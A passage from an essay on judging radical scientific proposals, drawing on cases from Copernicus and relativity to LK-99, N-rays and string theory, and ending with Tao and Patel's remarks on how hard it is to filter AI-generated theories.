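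Dan Garisto described in *Nature* how other scientists explained both observations. Prashant Jain, a chemist in Illinois, recognised the temperature at which LK-99's resistance dropped, because copper sulfide changes structure at about 104°C and its resistance falls sharply below that point. The recipe for LK-99 leaves a lot of copper and sulfur behind. A Chinese team made samples with 5 and 70 per cent copper sulfide, and only the second showed a sudden drop in resistance. The floating piece always had one edge resting on the magnet, and a second Chinese team showed that ordinary magnetism could hold it up that way.

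Samples varied so much that a believer could still have blamed a failure on the recipe. To remove that doubt, Puphal, Akbar and colleagues grew pure crystals without sulfur. *Single crystal synthesis, structure, and magnetism of Pb₁₀₋ₓCuₓ(PO₄)₆O* (2023) reported on 14 August, 23 days after the claim, that the crystals were transparent and barely conducted electricity.

Much of the early testing was hasty, but a slower study, *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023), reached the same conclusion. The Lincoln Daily News' *Superconductor claims are 'baseless' say South Korean experts* reports that eight Korean laboratories found no superconductivity either, and that the company did not supply its own samples when a scientific society asked for them. Some researchers are still studying related materials. *Glassy magnetic freezing of interacting clusters in LK-99-family materials* (2026)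 mentions "very intriguing behavior" above room temperature, but says the evidence does not yet meet the standard for a claim of superconductivity.

### Could anyone have told the difference?

Rousseau lists three marks of what he calls pathological science. The effect is close to the limit of detection, its supporters readily discard accepted theory, and they avoid or reject experiments that could prove them wrong.

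The first two marks would also have counted against correct theories. Stellar parallax was far below the limit of detection for centuries, and Einstein discarded the accepted idea of time. The third mark is more useful, because Blondlot refused a decisive test, whereas Einstein asked for more varied measurements after Kaufmann's results. But Einstein could be just as stubborn in conversation. Ball quotes him saying that if the 1919 eclipse measurements had contradicted his theory, he "would have been sorry for the dear Lord, for the theory is correct".

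Relativity's supporters were also right to suspect the instruments more than once. In 2011 European physicists reported that particles called neutrinos had travelled faster than light, which relativity forbids. According to Slate, the causes were a badly fitted optical cable and a clock running at the wrong speed. People who blame the apparatus are sometimes right, so their doing so does not by itself show that a theory is false. In the failed cases, tests designed to make that excuse irrelevant, such as measuring heavy water or working in Pons's own laboratory, settled the matter.

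These failures, like the famous successes, are a biased sample. People remember them because the claims were spectacular and publicly refuted. Most were also claims to have observed something new, which other laboratories could easily check by repeating the work. A mistaken theory that is harder to check can last much longer.

### Wrong ideas that looked right

In 1772 the German astronomer Johann Bode publicised a rule for the planets' distances from the Sun. If the Earth's distance is 1, the rule is

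distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ,

where *n* is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury gets 0.4 alone. The rule fitted the six known planets fairly well if astronomers left an empty place at *n* = 3, between Mars and Jupiter.

| Body | Distance by the rule | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres (found in 1801) | 2.8 | 2.77 |
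| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Uranus (found in 1781) | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune (found in 1846) | 38.8 | 30.1 |

William Herschel then discovered Uranus within about 2 per cent of the next distance in the series, and Giuseppe Piazzi found the small body Ceres in the empty place. These two successful predictions impressed astronomers so much that Adams and Le Verrier both started from Bode's distance when they calculated where to look for Neptune. They found the right direction, but Neptune was much nearer than the rule predicted, so the rule failed after 74 years. Tao told Patel that the rule was a numerical fluke, and that Kepler had been lucky when he based his own law of planetary periods on the same six planets. In Kepler's lifetime, nobody could have told from how well his law fit the data that it would last.

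Vulcan, the planet that was supposed to explain Mercury's motion, had even stronger support. Soon after Le Verrier announced in 1859 that unseen matter near the Sun must be pulling on Mercury, a French country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to him that he had seen a small dark disc cross the Sun. Le Verrier questioned him, believed him, and calculated that the new planet circled the Sun in just under 20 days, at about a seventh of the Earth's distance from it.

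Vulcan contradicted no accepted theory and would have explained a real anomaly. An observer had reported seeing it, and the eminent astronomer Le Verrier supported the idea. Two experienced American observers thought they saw such a planet during the eclipse of 1878, but others did not. Photographs taken at eclipses in the early 1900s showed nothing bright enough to be Vulcan. In 1915, 56 years after Le Verrier's announcement, general relativity explained the anomaly without a new planet.

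A proposal can fit the early evidence well and still probably be wrong. In the invented example, more than nine in ten of the proposals that fitted the evidence were wrong.

### Do some proposals belong to a better class?

A defender of a radical idea can accept this arithmetic and still object that the base rate covers too broad a group, since it includes theories by people who hadn't mastered the subject. Copernicus and Einstein had mastered theirs, and their theories explained a great deal that had seemed coincidental. Proposals like theirs form a much smaller group, probably with a much higher success rate.

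This is a good reply. Suppose that 1 in 5 proposals of this better kind is correct, and that 60 per cent of the correct ones and 80 per cent of the incorrect ones conflict with the evidence at first. A proposal in conflict then has a 16 per cent chance of being correct, compared with 0.6 per cent in the first example. That is too low to justify accepting the proposal but easily high enough to justify pursuing it. Ball rightly says that progress would be impossible if scientists dropped a theory as soon as one result seemed to contradict it. The conflict still lowers the chance from 20 per cent to 16, so the proposal looks promising because of who made it and how much it explains, despite the conflict.

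Each of the two qualifications excludes some of the failures. *Toward a general theory of pathological science* uses cold fusion as an example of researchers going wrong outside their own field, since Pons and Fleischmann were electrochemists making a claim about nuclear physics. But Blondlot was an expert on electromagnetic radiation and Deryagin was a leading authority on the chemistry of surfaces, so requiring competence alone would not have excluded Blondlot's N-rays or Deryagin's polywater. Requiring that a proposal explain a lot would have worked better, because neither solved any important puzzle that scientists already had.

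The success rate of the better class also has a limit. When several capable specialists make serious but incompatible proposals about the same thing, at most one can be right. In 1905 physicists had three formulas for how an electron's mass grows with speed, so at least two were wrong. Between 1912 and 1922 Abraham, Gunnar Nordström, Gustav Mie, Einstein and Whitehead all proposed new theories of gravity, and at most one of the five could be correct.

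A defender who counts only a narrow class of proposals must apply the same rule to the failures. In 1596 Kepler, one of the best mathematicians in Europe, proposed that the five regular solids, such as the cube and the tetrahedron, fit exactly between the spheres of the six planets. This explained both the number of planets and their distances. According to Tao, Tycho's data later showed that the distances were off by about 10 per cent. Einstein spent most of his last thirty years on theories meant to unite gravity with electromagnetism, and none of them worked.

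## How should a radical proposal be judged when it is hard to test?

A radical proposal can deserve years of work even if it is probably wrong. Choosing which proposals to work on, and which to believe, is hardest when decisive observations are impossible, very expensive or many years away. Kuhn, Lakatos, Feyerabend and Laudan all wrote about how scientists should choose between theories, and all drew on past cases whose outcome they knew. A fair test of their advice is what it would have led people to conclude at the time. Examples are an astronomer comparing Copernicus's system with Tycho's in 1590, and a physicist comparing Einstein's theory with Abraham's in 1906, just after Kaufmann's measurements.

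### Kuhn's five criteria

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, a 1973 lecture, Kuhn listed five features of a good theory: accuracy, consistency with other accepted theories, scope (it applies well beyond the facts it was meant to explain), simplicity (it brings order to facts that would otherwise seem unrelated) and fruitfulness (it leads to new discoveries).

Kuhn thought that scientists share these criteria but can reasonably disagree about how to apply them. Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's in that it needed only one circle per planet, rather than two, to explain the planets' general behaviour, but calculating a planet's position took no less work. Even accuracy can favour both sides. In the eighteenth century, the oxygen theory of burning explained how weights change in chemical reactions, while the older phlogiston theory, in which burning things give off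 a substance, explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do.

Applied to the two test cases, the criteria give mixed results.

| Criterion | Copernicus or Tycho, 1590 | Einstein or Abraham, 1906 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Equal for the planets | Abraham for fast electrons, Einstein for the ether experiments |
| Consistency | Tycho, mostly | Abraham, in part, since he kept the ether |
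| Scope | About equal | Einstein |
| Simplicity | Copernicus for the planets, Tycho for the stars | Einstein |
| Fruitfulness | Too early to say | Too early to say |

Einstein comes out slightly ahead in 1906, but Copernicus does not in 1590. Fruitfulness later counted strongly for both, but nobody could use it at the time. Kuhn accepted this uncertainty, writing that a historian will never find the point at which resisting a new theory becomes illogical. He recommended trusting the collective judgement of trained specialists. In 1911 that would have meant siding with the German theorists who accepted relativity, but in 1590 with the large majority who thought the Earth stood still.

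*Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* discusses a more basic problem raised by the philosopher Samir Okasha. Suppose accuracy ranks three theories in the order A, B, C, consistency ranks them B, C, A, and simplicity ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so counting criteria produces no winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet a few reasonable conditions in every case. Okasha concluded that Kuhn's criteria cannot determine a choice at all. The problem is less serious if a scientist can judge how much better one theory is than another, not just which is better.

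In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, John Norton objects to Kuhn calling the criteria for judging theories "values", because the word suggests that people are free to choose them. Two people with opposite values can agree to disagree, but if they disagree about whether the Earth moves, one of them is wrong.

### Lakatos and the progress of a theory

In *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) proposed judging theories by how they develop. He thought scientists work on research programmes, not single theories. Each programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravity. It also has a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they are willing to change, such as how the atmosphere bends light. A programme is progressive if it keeps predicting new facts and some of the predictions succeed. It is degenerating if its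 supporters only adjust it to fit facts they already know.

Lakatos used Kaufmann as one of his examples. He said that Kaufmann refuted relativity in the year it was published, but that this mattered little because Einstein's programme went on to predict the bending of starlight. A physicist in 1906 could not have known that it would. Abraham had published his formula before Kaufmann made his most precise measurements, which agreed with it. By Lakatos's standard, Abraham's programme could well have looked like the progressive one.

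Lakatos wanted scientists to be lenient with new programmes, which might take decades to make successful predictions, and he did not claim to offer "instant rationality". He also thought a scientist could honestly stay with a degenerating programme and try to revive it. Feyerabend objected that a standard with no time limit forbids nothing, because a scientist who is allowed to wait ten years for a programme to recover can always ask for ten more. Lakatos had urged Feyerabend to write down his ideas for a joint book, but died before writing his reply (Motterlini 2013).

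Lakatos and Elie Zahar applied Lakatos's method to Copernicus in *Why did Copernicus's research programme supersede Ptolemy's?*, an essay included in Lakatos's *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978). Whether the heliocentric theory was progressive depends on what counts as a new fact. If it must be something nobody had observed before, the theory had no success until Galileo saw the phases of Venus in 1610 (misdated to 1616 in the essay). Zahar proposed that a known fact should also count if the theory's author had not designed the theory to explain it. By that definition, the theory was progressive from the day it appeared.

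One of the essay's examples concerns how often planets move backwards. Let *T* be the time a planet takes to circle the Sun and *t* the time between its backward motions, both in years. If the Earth circles the Sun once a year, then

1/*T* = 1 − 1/*t* for a planet outside the Earth's orbit, and

1/*T* = 1 + 1/*t* for a planet inside it.

Mars moves backwards every 2.135 years, so 1/*T* is 0.532 and its orbital period, *T*, is 1.88 years. Venus moves backwards every 1.6 years, which gives an orbital period of 0.615 years, or about 225 days. Because 1/*T* must be positive, the time between backward motions, *t*, must be more than one year for every outer planet, and it is. Ptolemy's system fits the same facts only because he set the speed of each epicycle to match the Sun's motion.

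### Were the early Copernicans just lucky?

Many scholars have concluded that nobody before 1600 had a good reason to prefer Copernicus. Crupi (2023), in *The case of early Copernicanism*, defends Lakatos and Zahar against this view, but replaces Zahar's question about what an author had in mind with a logical test. An observed fact F strongly supports a theory T if:

- F follows from T together with some other observed fact, E;
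- F does not follow from T alone;
- E and F are logically independent.

For example, Mercury lines up with the Sun more often than Venus does. If the planets circle the Sun in order of their periods, this means Mercury has the smallest orbit, and so must also move backwards more often than Venus. The claim that the planets circle the Earth on combinations of circles has no such consequence until an astronomer specifies the sizes and speeds of the circles. Crupi lists nine facts of this kind.

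Crupi's argument is convincing against Ptolemy but not against Tycho. Neil Thomason complained in 1992 that Lakatos and Zahar ignored Tycho, and Crupi replies that Tycho's system is only a minor variant of Ptolemy's. He therefore describes the core of both as the claim that the planets circle the Earth. This leaves out Tycho's central claim, that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. If the core includes that claim, all nine facts follow from Tycho's system as easily as from Copernicus's, because the planets' positions relative to the Earth and Sun are the same in both. Crupi cannot object that Tycho borrowed the arrangement, because his test ignores how a theory was devised. In 1590 these facts were strong evidence that the planets circle the Sun, but no evidence that the Earth moves.

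### Feyerabend on contradicting the facts

In *Against Method*, Feyerabend advised scientists to develop hypotheses that contradict well-confirmed theories, and even well-established facts. He argued that statements of fact contain hidden assumptions. For example, people say they see a stone fall straight down from a tower, but they see only that it stays close to the tower. To conclude that it falls straight down, they must assume that the tower is at rest. Such a familiar assumption is hard to notice until someone proposes a theory that denies it.

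The history of the star discs supports him, because astronomers had little reason to doubt that the discs were real until the heliocentric theory implied gigantic stars. Physicists would also have had less reason to improve on Kaufmann's measurements if Einstein and Planck had given up relativity.

But Feyerabend's advice gives no way to tell which of the contradictory hypotheses is right. A physicist could have used it to justify defending N-rays after Wood's visit, or Abraham's electron after 1917. It is better advice for a field, which benefits if a few people explore unlikely ideas, than for one person deciding what to believe. Lakatos and Zahar replied that it is rational to work on a theory before anyone has shown it to be superior, because otherwise almost all of the history of science would be irrational.

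### Working on a theory without believing it

Laudan developed this point in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), where he distinguished pursuing a theory from accepting it. He thought scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems so far, after allowing for its difficulties. They may pursue a theory that is solving problems faster than its rivals, even if it has solved few so far. A scientist can therefore use one theory while working on another without being inconsistent.

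This distinction fits Planck's attitude to relativity in 1906, and a sensible astronomer's attitude to Copernicus in 1570.

Laudan's rule, which is to pursue the theory that is solving problems fastest, is less successful. Copernicans solved few new problems in the half-century after 1543 by supposing that the Earth moved, so the rule would have given Kepler little reason to choose their theory in the 1590s. Research on polywater, a supposed new form of water later traced to impurities, seemed to be advancing quickly in 1970. Often only later scientists can tell whether a problem has really been solved.

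A more usable rule is to weigh the resources the work requires against the value of a correct result. If a correct result would be worth 100 times the resources needed to study a theory, the theory is worth studying when it has more than a 1 per cent chance of being right. The same small chance would not justify rewriting textbooks or building an instrument that costs billions. Kepler risked mainly his own time, and he could have learned a great deal about Mars even if the Earth had been at rest.

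A theory also needs some use while it is still immature. Mao (2026), in *Heliocentrism and mimicry*, compares the early heliocentric theory with butterflies that evolved to look like poisonous ones. Natural selection preserves a faint resemblance only if it already deters some predators. Similarly, Copernicus's mathematics was useful early on, even to astronomers who did not believe that the Earth moved.

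### Four practical questions

The historical cases suggest some questions that people can ask before a decisive test is possible.

The first question is which auxiliary assumption the objection depends on, and whether anyone has checked it independently. The assumption is often much easier to test than the theory. Nobody measured stellar parallax until 1838, but in 1637 Horrocks found evidence that the stars' discs were not real, using only a telescope and the Moon. Kaufmann's result depended on a single kind of apparatus, and Kelvin's age for the Earth depended on an untested assumption about how heat moves deep underground. Checking does not always help the new theory. Jeffreys's objection to Wegener's proposed forces used well-tested physics and was correct.

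It also matters which part of a theory an objection threatens. In 1504 Copernicus noted that Mars was more than two degrees ahead of its position in the Alfonsine Tables, and Saturn one and a half degrees behind. As Mao points out, an astronomer could have reduced these errors by changing the numbers in Ptolemy's models, so they were not a reason to conclude that the Earth moves.

A radical proposal can also be judged by whether the defence against an objection leads to a new test. Adams and Le Verrier defended Newton's theory by predicting where observers would find another planet. Rothmann's defence, that God could have made stars as large as he liked, led to no prediction. But a defence can fail its test even when the theory is correct, as Mendeleev's did when he claimed that tellurium's weight had been measured wrongly.

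Third, does the proposal remove a coincidence that its rivals do not explain? Copernicus did this better than Ptolemy, but no better than Tycho. Einstein explained why the current in a wire is the same whether the wire or the magnet moves. His theory of gravity explained why the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on, which Newton's theory had left unexplained. But people can find patterns that mean nothing. Kepler's five regular solids can be placed in the five gaps between the planets in 120 orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), so a fairly good match for one order was less impressive than it looked.

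Finally, a proposal can be judged by whether the case for it gets stronger with time. The evidence for special relativity grew as physicists used better and more varied methods, while the evidence for polywater disappeared when chemists cleaned their samples. But a correct theory can make little progress for decades if nobody has the right instruments, as continental drift did between about 1930 and 1950.

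The table shows roughly how five proposals would have done at the time.

| Proposal | Main objection depended on an unchecked assumption? | Defence led to a practical test? | Removed a coincidence? | Improving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heliocentric theory, 1600 | Yes | No | Yes, but so did Tycho's system | Hardly |
| Special relativity, 1907 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continental drift, 1930 | No | No | Yes | Slowly |
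| Vulcan, 1860 | No strong objection | Yes | No, but it explained an anomaly | Too early to say |
| N-rays, 1906 | No | Yes, but Blondlot refused it | No | No |

The questions clearly separate relativity from N-rays. Asking them in 1860 would not have revealed that Vulcan did not exist, and they give only weak support to the heliocentric theory as it stood in 1600. They also come from cases whose outcomes are known, so they rely on some of the same hindsight as the philosophers' rules. The first question is the most useful, because answering it usually identifies something that people can measure.

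### Theories beyond present tests

String theory raises the same difficulty today. In this theory, the basic particles of matter are different vibrations of tiny strings, and a single framework covers both gravity and quantum mechanics. To observe the strings directly, physicists would probably need energies about a million billion times those of the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator.

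The philosopher Richard Dawid, who trained as a physicist, argued in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) that physicists can still have good reasons to trust string theory. They have searched for a long time without finding a satisfactory alternative. The theory has also explained things it was not designed to explain. Earlier theories that physicists developed in a similar way have often passed their tests eventually. His main example is the Standard Model of particle physics, which includes the Higgs boson, predicted in 1964 and found in 2012.

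The cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk replied in *Nature* in December 2014 with *Defend the integrity of physics*. They argued that a theory must be testable to count as science, and that elegance and explanatory power cannot replace experiments. They also complained that supporters can protect hard-to-test theories from unfavourable results. For example, many versions of string theory use supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a heavier partner. When experiments fail to find these partners, a supporter can say that they are too heavy for those experiments to detect.

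Dawid's argument from the lack of alternatives depends on how good physicists are at finding them. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that no satisfactory rival to a theory exists, in which case the theory is correct. If rivals do exist, suppose it has a 1 in 5 chance of being correct. Its overall chance is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36 per cent. Physicists now search for a rival and find none. If they would have missed existing rivals half the time, the chance that there are none rises to

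0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33 per cent,

and the theory's chance of being correct rises to 47 per cent. If they would have missed them nine times out of ten, it rises only to 37 per cent.

The history of science gives reason to worry about missed alternatives. Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age left out nuclear fusion, which no physicist of his day knew about. Dawid's argument from past successes needs a base rate that includes failures. In 1974, for example, Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed an elegant theory that united three of the basic forces. Its simplest version predicted that protons decay, but experiments in the 1980s did not find decays at the predicted rate.

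Dawid is right that a long, unsuccessful search for alternatives is some evidence for a theory, but it is much weaker evidence than a successful experiment. Such a search can justify paying some physicists to pursue string theory. Ellis and Silk have the better case about whether to accept the theory, because Dawid's reasons depend on physicists' judgement of their own past successes and of how thoroughly they have searched for alternatives.

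### Lagerros on deep learning

A commenter on Lagerros's essay *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside* suggested string theory as a modern counterpart of the heliocentric theory. Lagerros chose deep learning, in which computers learn from data by adjusting networks of simple connected units. He pointed out that researchers invented several of its main techniques in the twentieth century and worked on them for decades before computers were fast enough to produce impressive results.

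That is a fair example of pursuit producing results, but Lagerros chose it after deep learning had succeeded. The comparison leaves out researchers who spent decades on methods that never worked. Another commenter made a similar point about Copernicus's supporters, and suggested that most scientists who were just as headstrong are now forgotten.

Lagerros also suggested that a powerful enough method can make a bad design look good. He compared deep networks, which can fit very complicated data, with astronomers who kept adding epicycles to a false theory. The worry may be reasonable for deep learning, but Gingerich's calculations count against this account of the astronomy. Lakatos and Zahar, whose essay Lagerros cites, call the endlessly adjustable system of epicycles a myth that people invented after nineteenth-century mathematicians showed how sums of simple motions can reproduce complicated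 ones.

Lagerros's best advice is to be careful with arguments that reject a theory because it has an absurd consequence. He thinks Tycho and others should have asked whether the consequence was really absurd, and accepted what the heliocentric theory implied. He is right about the immense distance of the stars, but he never mentions the giant stars, which made Tycho's objection much stronger. Rothmann and Kepler accepted that the stars were giant, and they were wrong. Instead of accepting that conclusion, astronomers needed to check the premise about the stars' apparent discs.

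Commenters corrected several other points in the essay:

- Lagerros wrote that seventeenth-century observers failed to detect the changing size of Venus, but Galileo saw it in 1610.
- He wrote that Galileo had probably mistaken Saturn's rings for moons of Jupiter. Galileo really did see Jupiter's moons, and it was Saturn's rings that he took for moons of Saturn.
- He called the argument from falling objects correct because they do drift slightly, but the real drift is tiny and in the opposite direction to the one the argument predicted.

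The commenters also disagreed about the lesson. One thought the Copernicans had followed an intellectual fashion that happened to be right, and that a sensible person would have kept both theories in mind. Another said that anyone who copied their stubbornness would usually fail, although science as a whole benefits from having a few such people. Lagerros replied that the heliocentric theory had been more plausible at the time, and that he had overstated the case against it to balance what schools teach. His claim about plausibility is easier to defend if the comparison is with Ptolemy's system rather than Tycho's.

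### Sorting theories produced by AI

In a conversation with Patel in March 2026, Tao said that AI can now produce ideas with almost no effort, so the hard part is now checking them and deciding which ones matter. Scientists can debate a single paper and agree about it within a few years, but they cannot do this for thousands of new theories a day. He added that many journals already report a flood of AI-generated submissions.

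Patel and Tao doubt that correct theories always look better than incorrect ones. If they are right, better checking may not be enough. Their main example is Copernicus. They said his theory was less accurate than Ptolemy's, but Tycho's comparisons contradict this for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Their general point does not depend on Copernicus, though, because Kaufmann's measurements did fit Abraham's theory better than Einstein's.

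A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose AI systems produce 10,000 theories, of which 10 are correct, and reviewers use a quick test that passes only 5 per cent of the incorrect ones, or about 500. If the test also passes 9 of the 10 correct theories, about 1 in 57 of the theories that pass is correct. If correct theories often look bad at first and only 4 pass, about 1 in 126 is correct, and reviewers have rejected six correct theories. Relaxing the test would save some of those six, but would also let through many more incorrect theories.

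A radical proposal is much easier to judge where a quick and reliable test exists. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language, however strange the proof looks. Patel noted that Newton could compare his theory of gravity with the Moon's motion, while Darwin's evidence had to build up from many sources. He suggested that this difference helps explain why Darwin's theory came almost two centuries after Newton's, although it seems simpler. If he is right, AI may advance fastest in subjects with quick tests, even when the ideas are harder.

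Patel also asked how anyone would recognise an idea as important as the bit, the basic unit of information, if it appeared among millions of AI-written papers. Tao answered that much depends on "the test of time", because an idea's value often becomes clear only when other people find uses for it. He doubted that a computer could learn to score such ideas objectively, since their success also depends on how scientists explain them and on what others have already adopted. But he thought citations and conference mentions might be useful signs of progress. These would measure how much attention an idea gets, and a false idea can get a lot of attention too, as polywater did.
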